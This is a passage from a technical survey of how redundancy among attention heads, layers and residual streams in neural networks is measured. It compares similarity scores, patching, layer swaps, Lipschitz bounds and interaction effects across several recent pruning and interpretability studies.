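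The similarity between two heads did not predict how well one could replace the other. Chen and colleagues ranked the five candidates by their substitution scores and by several measures that need less computation, then averaged the rank correlations over 861 cases. The average correlation was 0.009 for the cosine similarity between the vectors that the heads add to the residual stream, 0.018 for the similarity of their attention patterns and −0.005 for that of their weights. Taylor importance, which uses the gradient to estimate how much a head affects the loss, had a higher correlation of 0.24, but it describes a single head rather than a relation between two. An exact copy of a head's output would be a perfect substitute, but the comparison covers heads within the same layer, few of which are likely to be near-copies.

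The best substitute also changed from image to image. For a typical head, the substitute that was most often best ranked first on only 31% of 32 images, close to the roughly 29% expected from picking one of the five at random for each image. The choice was more than noise, because the best substitute stayed the same in 83% of cases after a mild colour change and in 50% after a horizontal flip, but in only 17% between different images. Substitution therefore depends on the input, as removal does.

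Direction mattered less. Among 5,760 pairs of heads, the median difference in score between the two directions was 0.08, but in about 4% of pairs the score was above 0.10 in one direction and no higher than 0 in the other.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how many heads a model can lose at once. For each of 448 images, they tested every way of keeping three, six or nine of the 12 heads in the last layer of ViT-B/16, an image classifier. They removed the other heads without rescaling the ones they kept. They then compared two subsets, the one with the lowest KL divergence and the one selected by Taylor importance.

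| Heads kept | KL, best subset | KL, Taylor subset | Same prediction as intact model, best subset | Same prediction, Taylor subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

For almost every image, half the heads in this layer were redundant if the criterion is an unchanged prediction. But the search used all the results to select a different subset for each image, so it doesn't show that any fixed set of six heads is redundant.

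Scores for pairs of heads cannot replace such a search, because two removed heads may depend on the same substitute. Chen and colleagues used results from pairwise and joint removals to train a small network to choose the subset of heads based on the residual stream before the layer. The network's subsets had 43% to 49% lower KL divergence than those chosen by Taylor importance.

Larger models had better substitutes, but they also have more heads to choose from. The average score of the best substitute rose from 0.34 in the smallest vision transformer to 0.60 in the largest, and from 0.27 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.44 in the 14-billion-parameter one. When each head had just two candidates, the score in the vision transformers rose only from 0.34 to 0.37, and was lower in the two middle sizes. In the Qwen2.5 models it still rose from 0.16 to 0.27.

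### Copying a layer and exchanging two layers

Garcia studies substitution between whole layers, but replaces weights instead of activations. A patched activation is a fixed vector, whereas a layer with new weights computes its output from whatever residual stream reaches it.

Replacement copies the weights of layer j over those of layer i, so the model runs layer j's computation twice and layer i's not at all. Interchange exchanges the weights of the two layers, so both computations still run but in the opposite order. Let p be the original model's output distribution, p_{i←j} the distribution after replacement and p_{i↔j} the distribution after interchange. The two distances are

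d_repl(i, j) = max( E KL(p ‖ p_{i←j}), E KL(p ‖ p_{j←i}) )

d_inter(i, j) = E KL(p ‖ p_{i↔j}).

If one layer always adds 3 to a running total and another always adds 5, swapping them leaves the sum at 8, so the interchange distance is zero. But replacing one with the other changes the sum to 6 or 10, and deleting one changes it to 5 or 3. A low interchange distance therefore shows that the order of two layers hardly matters, but both may still be necessary. Garcia argues that when the order does not matter, the layers act almost independently, and removing the weaker one should do limited harm. This is a reason to try the removal, but Garcia does not present it as a guarantee.

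The two distances differed widely in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Among the 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, the lowest replacement distance was 0.171, while 18 pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10, with a minimum of 0.056. In Llama-3.1-8B, both distances were small. Of its 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, 27 had a replacement distance below 0.05, and the interchange distance was lower still for every pair.

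Garcia then used each distance to choose layers to delete. The table gives the resulting increases in perplexity on Wikipedia text, along with those for one arbitrary set of layers.

| Model | Layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | not reported |
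| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, interchange was much better than replacement for choosing which layers to delete, and replacement did worse than an arbitrary choice. Part of interchange's advantage came from restricting the deletions of three and five layers to a cluster between layers 15 and 21. Without that restriction, the increases were 15.3% for three layers and 55.1% for five. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two distances led to almost equal damage, and with three layers deleted neither did noticeably better than the arbitrary set.

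The Llama results also show that a layer with a close substitute may not be safe to remove. Layers 11 and 12 had a replacement distance of only 0.005, so the model worked almost as well when one replaced the other. Yet deleting layer 11 raised perplexity by 9.2%, so the model still needs a layer at that position, though it can use either one's weights.

In a smaller test on Qwen3-8B, however, Garcia found that replacement distance between neighbouring layers tracked the degradation from removing single layers better than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62 respectively. Even so, the layers that replacement distance ranked as most redundant were poor choices for deletion.

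Garcia counts two layers as strongly similar if their replacement distance is below 0.05. If the relation Felicio measured for compressed models also holds here, the top token would change at about 3% to 13% of positions at a mean KL divergence of 0.05. Such layers may be similar enough for some uses, but swapping them would still change some predictions. Their weights may also be incompatible. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 had a replacement distance of 0.036, but merging them into one layer with averaged weights raised perplexity by 677%.

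## Whether one level implies the other

If patching a component leaves the later activations unchanged, the output must be unchanged too, provided that the activations match exactly and the comparison covers every route by which the component can affect the output.

### An exact match on every route

Let H be the full set of residual-stream vectors after the patched layer, one for each token position, and let F be the rest of the network, so the output is F(H). F is deterministic and its weights are fixed, so if the patched stream H̃ equals H, then F(H̃) equals F(H), whatever the later layers compute.

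A comparison that covers only some of the routes gives no such guarantee. Even if patching an attention head leaves the next MLP's output exactly the same, the head's output is in the residual stream and can still reach the unembedding without passing through that MLP. Comparing only one token position leaves a similar gap. A head writes only at its own position, so patching it at the third token does not immediately change the stream at the last token, but a later head can carry the difference there. The angular distance that Gromov and colleagues use compares only the last token, so even a distance of zero would not prove that a block of layers is safe to remove.

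During text generation, a patch can also affect later tokens through stored keys and values. Suppose a patch in layer 5 changes the residual stream at one token, and layer 10 restores it exactly. The keys and values that layers 6 to 10 stored for that token may still differ, and the model will use them when it generates later tokens.

The activations themselves also have to match. A CKA or correlation of 1 is not enough, as the earlier examples of doubled and rotated vectors showed.

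The other representation-level criterion, that a second component carries the same vector, does not imply that removing the first leaves the output unchanged. In the network Y = (A + B)/2 from the background section, A and B are identical, yet removing A halves the output.

### How much a small change can grow

Patched activations rarely match the clean ones exactly, so what matters in practice is how far a small difference can grow. Suppose a patch at layer ℓ changes the stream by a vector of length e. Suppose also that layer k can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor K_k, its Lipschitz constant. The difference is then at most K_{ℓ+1} e after the next layer, at most K_{ℓ+2} K_{ℓ+1} e after the one following, and so on. After the last layer, L,

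‖H̃_L − H_L‖ ≤ e · K_{ℓ+1} · K_{ℓ+2} · … · K_L.

*SIEVE* (2026), which is about making models of images and text forget selected information, derives this bound for interventions at several layers, adding one such product for each. *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) extends a bound of the same kind to the logits. That takes one more factor, ‖W_U‖, the most by which the unembedding matrix can stretch a vector:

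‖change in logits‖ ≤ ‖W_U‖ · K_{ℓ+1} · … · K_L · e.

A model that normalizes the stream before the unembedding needs a further factor for that step.

The bound sometimes guarantees that the answer stays the same. If the vector of logits moves by at most ε, the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2 ε. The most probable token therefore stays the same if its logit exceeds the runner-up's by more than √2 ε.

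With many later layers, the product quickly becomes too large to be useful. For example, if a change has length 0.01 with 20 layers still to come, and each layer can stretch a difference by at most 5%, the final difference is at most 0.027. If each layer can stretch it by 50%, the limit is 33, which rules out almost nothing. The actual difference may be much smaller, since a layer may stretch some directions and shrink others. *SIEVE* makes this point and adds that its bound covers only hidden states, not the probability of any particular answer.

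*Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* calculates each layer's constant as 1 plus the product of the constants of its parts, because the residual connection passes the difference on unchanged. Each layer's constant is therefore at least 1, so the bound cannot account for a later layer that cancels part of the difference.

The bound needs the length of the change, which the cosine score does not provide. For a small change at right angles to the stream, the score is roughly

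½ (e / ‖H‖)².

A change one tenth as long as the stream scores 0.005, and a change one hundredth as long scores 0.00005. Because the score depends on the square of the change's relative length, it shrinks faster than the change's possible effect on the output, which is proportional to that length.

### A change of 0.1 and a change of 10

Suppose the stream is (10, 0.1, 10) and the rest of the network outputs 100 times the second entry, which is 10. One component wrote the 0.1, and another wrote the 10 in the third entry.

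Removing the component that writes 0.1 leaves (10, 0, 10). The cosine between this stream and the original is √(200/200.01) ≈ 0.999975, which gives a score of 0.000025, but the output falls from 10 to 0. Removing the component that writes the third entry instead leaves (10, 0.1, 0). The cosine is then 0.71 and the score is 0.29, more than 10,000 times as high, but the output is still 10.

The criteria agree on two other removals. One takes away only 0.1 of the third entry, as if a separate component had written that part. The other takes away a component that wrote both the second and third entries.

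| | Output stays at 10 | Output falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Score below 0.0001** | remove 0.1 from the third entry | remove the 0.1 in the second entry |
| **Score of 0.29** | remove the 10 in the third entry | remove the second and third entries |

The Lipschitz bound, with a factor of 100, holds in all four cases. For the 0.1 in the second entry, the bound on the output change is 10, which equals the actual change. For the 10 in the third entry, the bound is 1,000 and the actual change is 0.

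A stricter threshold for the cosine score would not help. If the second entry is d and the later factor is 10/d, the output is still 10, and removing the entry still reduces it to 0. The score is about d²/400, so a small enough d puts it below any positive threshold.

### Low-scoring layers that a model needs

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that for any ε > 0 and any set of distinct labelled inputs, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and has a middle layer whose cosine score is ε, lower than any other layer's. Removing that layer makes the transformer label every input wrongly.

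A simpler version of their proof, in which all inputs belong to class 0, needs only three entries in the stream. The classifier compares the first entry, which counts for class 0, with the second, which counts for class 1. It ignores the third. With convenient numbers, the three layers do the following:

| Layer | What it does | Stream afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (0, 1, 0) | |
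| 1 | adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | multiplies the first entry by 101 and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full network predicts class 0 by 101 to 1. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the stream ends as (0, 1, 0) and the network predicts class 1.

The construction depends on a later layer that amplifies the small change and on a direction that the classifier ignores. The other layers can get high scores by making large changes in that direction. Hinostroza and colleagues believe that both features can arise in trained models, but the theorem shows only that such a network exists.

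The score was tested by removing single layers from three language models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. The test covered the 28 middle layers of each model and left out the first two and last two, which are clearly important. If the score were a good guide, removing high-scoring layers would reduce accuracy the most, so the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy would be strongly negative. It was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so a linear relation with the score would account for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation.

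Layer 16 of OLMo comes close to the theorem's worst case. Its score is very low, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by score and by actual damage, and the two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. This figure is not very informative, because a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, and even a good measure would often miss by a place or two. Their count of substantial errors, which made up 53.6% of cases, is more useful.

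Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement method. On four of the ten datasets, the score is an average over all tokens of long, concatenated texts, while the accuracy depends only on the last token of each example. A layer that matters mainly at the last token could have a low average score for that reason alone.

The effect on accuracy also varied between tasks much more than the cosine score, which was much the same on every dataset. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems but by only about 1% on programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems and lowered it by about 6% on the programming ones. This would be expected if different tasks use different directions of the residual stream, since the score gives all directions equal weight.

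### Large changes that leave the output alone

The converse inference, from an unchanged output to unchanged activations, fails for several reasons.

The change may lie in the behavioural null-space, in a direction that no later component uses, like the third entry in the worked example. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) create such directions by adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights to a trained image classifier. These neurons can change the hidden representation by any amount without changing the output.

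In a transformer, a direction is rarely unread in this strict sense, because the final normalization depends on the length of the whole stream. Removing the third entry in the worked example shortens the stream from 14.1 to 10.0. If the network divided by this length before computing its output, the output would rise by 41%. When all logits grow by the same factor, the most probable token stays the same but its probability rises. A component that writes only in such a direction would count as redundant when measured by accuracy, but perhaps not when measured by KL divergence.

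A later component may also read the change without responding to it, because its response is flat over that range. In the OR network, Y = min(1, A + B) stays at 1 when A + B falls from 2 to 1. Similarly, a ReLU neuron does not respond when its input rises from −3 to −1, since its activation is 0 in both cases. This effect, called saturation, depends on the starting point, unlike an unread direction. The neuron would have responded if its input had risen from −1 to 1.

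Accuracy can also plateau across later layers. Hinostroza and colleagues recount earlier findings that a model's most probable token often settles well before the last layer. Later layers can still change the residual stream and the logits without changing the answer.

Finally, a later component may respond to the patch and undo its effect. In the earlier example with a stand-in, removing head A took 2.0 from the logit difference, and head B added back 1.7. Whether the representation looks changed then depends on where the researcher compares it. The whole difference is visible just after A, but little of it remains after B if B writes in the same direction as A. If B writes in another direction that also favours the right name, the stream still looks different after B even though the output has almost recovered.

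Different experiments can tell these three explanations apart:

| Explanation | Response of later components | Experiment that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unread direction | none | patch again with other values and with other components removed; the output never changes |
| Saturation | none at this starting point | remove another contributor first; the patch now has an effect |
| Compensation | they change what they write | freeze the later components; the patch now has an effect |

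Only an unread direction makes a component irrelevant in the sense defined in the background section. Saturation and compensation can both occur when a component contributes to the model's computation in the clean run.

### The same information and a different reader

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity, which seems to contradict Hinostroza's theorem.

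Their definitions use conditional mutual information, I(P; Q | R), which measures how much Q still reveals about P once R is known. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X. They are representationally similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

so that neither contains anything about the input that the other lacks. For a task with right answer Y, they are functionally similar if

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

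so that neither contains anything about the answer that the other lacks.

If Y is a function of X, two representations with the same information about X also have the same information about Y. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity on every such task. The converse does not hold. Suppose the input is two independent coin tosses and the task is to report the first. If Z₁ records both tosses and Z₂ records only the first, they contain the same information about the answer, but Z₁ contains one more bit about the input.

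The theorem concerns what an ideal classifier could predict from each representation. Almudévar and Ortega state that functional similarity requires the same predictions only from perfect classifiers, not from any two arbitrary ones. In a patching experiment, the rest of the network takes the place of the classifier, and training has already fixed its weights.

Hinostroza's general construction, for any number of classes, satisfies both theorems. Before the crucial layer, the stream already encodes the correct class, but in entries that the classifier does not use. The layer copies this information into the entries that the classifier does use. The stream before the layer and the stream after it determine each other, so they are representationally similar by Almudévar and Ortega's definition. An ideal classifier could identify the class from either one, but the actual classifier can do so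 only from the copy, so removing the layer reduces its accuracy from 100% to 0%.

The two papers also define similarity differently. Two streams with a cosine of 0.999975 need not contain the same information. If the second entry in the worked example were 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for another, and the other entries never varied, removing that entry would hardly change the angle but would erase all the stream's information about the class. The two streams would then not be similar by the information-based definition.

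Braun and colleagues show that a network's hidden activations can vary widely without changing its output if the weights applied to them can change too. For example, a network that computes h = 2x and outputs 3h gives the same result, 6x, as one that computes h = 20x and outputs 0.3h, although their hidden activations differ by a factor of ten. If a researcher instead patches the first network so that h is ten times as large, it outputs 60x, because it still multiplies h by 3.

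An analysis of all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network found that the same function can arise from almost arbitrary hidden representations. The same study re-optimized the weights of a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. Networks with identical hidden representations can also compute different functions if their output weights differ. This can't happen in a patching experiment, where both runs use the same output weights.

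A network has less of this freedom if it must also tolerate noise in its weights. Braun and colleagues prove that in the linear networks that best tolerate such noise, the similarities between hidden representations must reflect the task. Tolerance to input noise imposes no such limit. Training that favours small weights could therefore make similarity a better guide to function than the worst cases suggest.

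Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, using stitching, which trains a simple map from one layer's activations to another's and then runs the second network's remaining layers on the result. Over 12,459 pairs of layers, the stitched network was more likely to keep over 95% of the original accuracy as the similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity did equally well. Because the map is trained, the experiment does not show what would happen if a researcher patched in one layer's activations unaltered. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) also shows that a stitching map can use directions that the first network does not use.

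An adapted reader is a realistic assumption when engineers retrain a model after removing layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of a model's layers and trained it a little further, the method of choosing the layers made hardly any difference, and even random choices were competitive. The method did matter when they removed half the layers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the retrained models scored 42.2 when the removed layers were chosen by accuracy, 31.2 when chosen by cosine score and 20.5 when chosen at random. Retraining can evidently adapt the remaining layers to a changed stream, but only to a limited extent.

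*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the difference between matching a representation and using it in trained language models. The paper fits a linear map from the activations of one Pythia model or layer to those of another, then composes the map with a random rotation. CKA stays the same because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map. R² falls to about −0.96. A prediction with the right variance but no relation to its target would score about −1, so the rotated map is almost useless.

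The paper then tests each map by intervention. The test perturbs the first model, carries the perturbation through the map into the second, and checks whether the two outputs change in the same way. A similarity test that required CKA or R² to exceed 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 deliberately false maps. The intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the genuine map in all four setups.

### Ablate and rescue

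Chen and colleagues found that similarity between heads hardly predicted which could replace which. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a parallel at a larger scale, in a 781-million-parameter language model with four residual streams instead of one. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the four streams, computes a single vector, and distributes it among them. The streams also mix between layers.

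In the middle layers, CKA divides the streams into two groups with similar activations. To find out whether similar streams can do the same work, Peng and colleagues set two streams, i and j, to zero at one layer and measure the KL divergence from the intact model. They then restore stream i to its clean value, leave j at zero, and measure again:

Recovery(i restored, j ablated) = 1 − KL(j ablated) / KL(i and j ablated).

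Throughout, they hold the mixing weights at their values from the clean run. These are the averages over all layers for two of the pairs:

| Restored | Still ablated | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stream 0 | Stream 2 | 80.6% |
| Stream 2 | Stream 0 | 74.8% |
| Stream 3 | Stream 1 | 82.4% |
| Stream 1 | Stream 3 | 66.6% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are functionally redundant, since either can restore most of the output. Streams 1 and 3 are unequal despite their relatively high similarity. CKA cannot detect this inequality because it gives a pair the same value in both directions.

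The inequality is better supported than the redundancy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two streams each contribute half of a shift and neither can compensate for the other, ablating one causes a quarter of the KL divergence that ablating both does. That gives a recovery of 75% in both directions, and the figures for streams 0 and 2 are not far from that. The approximation is rough here because the divergences are large, but a recovery of 75% or 80% is not by itself evidence that one stream can compensate for another. Measuring the shift in the logits directly would make the result easier to interpret.

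### Where similarity does carry signal

None of this means that similarity is useless. Kim and Lim compared it with a direct measure of how much one layer's computation depends on another's. Let g_i(h) be the vector that layer i adds to the stream h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, they compute

δ_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h),

the difference that layer i's vector makes to what layer j writes. They divide its length by the length of the vector that layer j writes when layer i is present, and call the result coordination. A value of 0 means that layer j writes the same vector with or without layer i.

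In all seven models tested (five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B), pairs of layers with a higher CKA tended to coordinate less, with rank correlations from −0.66 in Pythia-1B to −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B. Similarity is therefore some evidence of how layers interact, though it is weaker evidence in some models than in others. A layer that coordinates weakly with others is not necessarily dispensable, because what it writes may affect the output directly.

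Removing blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers gave a more practical test. If high similarity indicated redundancy, blocks with a higher CKA would cause a smaller rise in perplexity, and the rank correlation would be negative. It ranged from −0.44 to −0.81 in the Pythia models and from −0.69 to −0.71 in OLMo-1B, but in Amber-7B it was +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07 for the three block sizes. These examples show what the correlations mean in terms of perplexity:

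| Model | Layers removed | Intact model | Highest-CKA block removed | Lowest-CKA block removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | 22.0 | 47.7 | 1,782.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 4 | 24.4 | 183.4 | 2,866.1 |
| Amber-7B | 2 | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |

In Pythia and OLMo, using CKA to choose which block of layers to remove avoids disastrous removals, but even the least harmful of the chosen removals, two layers of Pythia-2.8B, raised perplexity by about 65%. In Amber, removing the block chosen by CKA does more harm than removing the other block. Part of the success in Pythia may be due to position alone, since the lowest-CKA block was in the early layers in 13 of 15 cases. A rule against removing early layers might do nearly as well.

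These results support similarity more than Hinostroza's, which showed almost no relation in OLMo. Differences in the model and methods could explain this. Kim and Lim used a smaller OLMo model, removed whole blocks rather than single layers, and measured perplexity rather than accuracy on specific tasks. They also included blocks near the start of the network, while Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the layers at both ends. Similarity may distinguish essential early layers from the rest more reliably than it ranks the layers in the middle.

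Another experiment by Kim and Lim shows that the size of a change alone cannot predict its effect. They subtracted the part of the stream that arises only when several adjacent layers act together, and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length at the same place. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector only doubled it. Subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and number of layers, though in Amber-7B the margin was often small.

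Similarity can even be a better guide than some downstream measures. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B with each of several methods, without retraining, and tested the pruned models on eight benchmarks. For each method, they chose what to remove using a sample of training data from all eight benchmarks.

| Basis for choosing what to remove | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing removed | 70.0% |
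| accuracy | 65.0% |
| cosine score | 60.1% |
| divergence of the output distribution | 55.4% |
| perplexity | 47.1% |

The cosine score did worse than accuracy but better than two measures based on the model's output. It took about 9 minutes to compute on average, while accuracy took 4.6 hours. It also depended less on the choice of data. When the sample came from a single dataset, the cosine score still led to a mean accuracy of about 60%. Choosing by accuracy on ordinary web text led to only 50.2%, another sign that redundancy depends on the task.

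## Redundancy among several components at once

In the toy network Y = min(1, A + B), A and B are each redundant alone but not together. Testing A alone leaves B in place, so it shows only that A is unnecessary when B is present.

Even components that don't depend on one another in this way can be redundant individually but not as a group, because small effects add up. If removing any one of ten components lowers the logit difference by 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.05, each counts as redundant on its own, but removing all ten lowers it by 0.4. To tell whether components depend on one another or their effects just add up, a researcher has to remove them together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects.

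### Pairwise interaction

Let D(S) be the damage from removing a set of components S, meaning the drop in the output measure from its clean value. The pairwise interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

I(A, B) = D({A, B}) − D({A}) − D({B}).

In the toy network this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for A and B, and 0 for A and the unread copy C. The same quantity can be written as

I(A, B) = [D({A, B}) − D({A})] − D({B}).

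The bracket is the damage from removing B once A has gone, so the interaction is how much B's importance grows when A is absent and, by symmetry, how much A's grows when B is absent. A positive value therefore indicates a backup. A negative value means that each component matters less without the other, as when one supplies information that the other uses. An interaction of zero doesn't rule out substitution. For example, if the output is (A + B)/2, the interaction is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, even though doubling B would make up for the loss of A.

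Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions between the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John. Removing one head in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by only 0.05, but removing it after the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, lowered it by 0.31, an interaction of +0.26. They also paired each S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, with each of the earlier heads that help to detect the repetition. All 36 interactions were negative, down to −0.50, because removing an earlier head leaves the S-inhibition heads with less information about the repetition.

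The sign has this meaning only if effects on the output measure add up when the components' contributions do. Suppose a model's log-odds in favour of a word beginning with a vowel are 5, and six neurons each contribute 1.67 to them. Removing one neuron causes a KL divergence of about 0.02, and removing all six causes 4.93, almost 50 times the sum of the single effects, even though the neurons don't interact in the log-odds. The six vowel neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B could therefore also be contributing additively. Logit differences are a safer measure for interactions.

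### Two readings of a negative sign

Published work disagrees about which sign of the interaction, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, indicates redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of heads whose joint removal does far more damage than removing its parts separately does in total, and calls this the signature of redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer used in particle physics, uses the term for the opposite result. Removing two first-layer heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while the drops from removing each alone totaled 2.244, giving an interaction of −1.512.

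The drops from removing each head alone averaged 1.122, so removing at least one of these heads alone did more damage than removing both. A head with an effect that large isn't redundant under a removal criterion. There is also no evidence here that either head can perform the other's function, since removing the second head reduced the damage.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the known name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is removed. This reversal, rather than spare capacity, accounts for the interaction of −2.52 between the two groups.

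A negative interaction does indicate redundancy when the researcher adds components instead of removing them. If the toy network starts with neither A nor B, adding either one raises Y from 0 to 1, and adding the other gains nothing more. The interaction of the gains is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Write Y₁₁ for the output with both components, Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ for the output with only one, and Y₀₀ for the output with neither. Then

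interaction of damages = Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₁₁ − Y₀₀,

interaction of gains = Y₁₁ + Y₀₀ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁.

One is always the negative of the other, provided that both experiments use the same four states of the network.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses two patterns from the philosophy of causation to explain why single replacements miss causes. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each would be enough alone, like the lightning and the match in Halpern's forest fire. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents another from taking effect, as Suzy's rock does to Billy's. A and B in the toy network overdetermine the output, while head A and its stand-in, from the discussion of total and direct effects, are a case of preemption.

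Mueller gives the example of two neurons, one responding to geographical terms and the other to political terms, that both excite a third neuron, which promotes the names of countries. Suppose the third neuron's response levels off once either of the first two is active. Removing only one of them then has little effect on text that contains both kinds of term, so a search that tests neurons one at a time would discard both. Testing on text with only one kind of term would show the effect of removing the neuron that responds to it, so Mueller recommends using varied data as well as testing sets of components.

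Mueller argues that researchers usually discard every component whose effect falls below a threshold, so they can miss a partial cause even if it has a small measurable effect, as one might expect in a continuous network. But Mueller also concedes that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each is still detectable, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Preemption, in contrast, was already known from backup heads.

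For preemption, Mueller expects a single ablation to find the acting cause and miss only the one held in reserve. This is true if the reserve compensates only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that known backups do compensate only partly, so ablating the original component usually still has a visible effect. If the reserve compensates fully, ablating either cause alone has no effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) accordingly treats both patterns as cases in which changing any single candidate leaves the outcome the same.

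In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate almost fully when the name mover heads are patched. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups, so ranking heads by this effect would put the backups first. They then averaged over many experiments, each patching a random set of heads and freezing some of the later components at their clean values, as in Halpern's definition of an actual cause. With this method, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

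Even in GPT-2 small, the heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so testing every set is impractical. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore trains a search to find the sets worth testing. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the study scored each ranking of heads by how much performance was lost when only its top few heads were removed, with 1 equal to the loss from removing every head. The average benefit over testing heads singly was small: rankings from single removals averaged 0.64, and those from the trained search averaged 0.65 with one setting per model. The causes that single tests miss may therefore often matter little for disabling a behaviour.

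### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways several components (the senders) can feed a later one (the receiver). In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver sums its senders' contributions.

The table extends the earlier comparison of removal and restoration to ADDER gates and to both senders at once. The senders, A and B, equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Each triple gives the change in output from patching A alone, B alone and both together.

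| Gate | Output | Drop when removed from the clean run | Interaction | Rise when restored in the corrupted run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | min(A, B) | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| OR | min(1, A + B) | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | A + B | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |

Removing senders one at a time reveals the senders of AND and ADDER gates, while restoring them one at a time reveals the senders of OR and ADDER gates. Most methods for finding circuits use only removal, so they miss the senders of OR gates, which are the ones that can stand in for each other. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do.

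The components that a one-directional search misses depend on its method. If a greedy search first removes A from an OR gate, the output doesn't change, so the search leaves A out for good. Removing B then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps B. It reports only one of the two senders, and the order of testing determines which. A gradient-based estimate reports neither, because small changes to the inputs around the clean state don't change an OR gate's output.

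Patching in both directions can still miss components. Consider an output that is active if A and B are both active or if E and F are both active. Removing any one of the four from the clean run changes nothing because the other pair is intact, and restoring any one in the corrupted run changes nothing because its partner is missing. To detect these components, the researcher must remove one member of each pair together or restore both members of one pair. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output.

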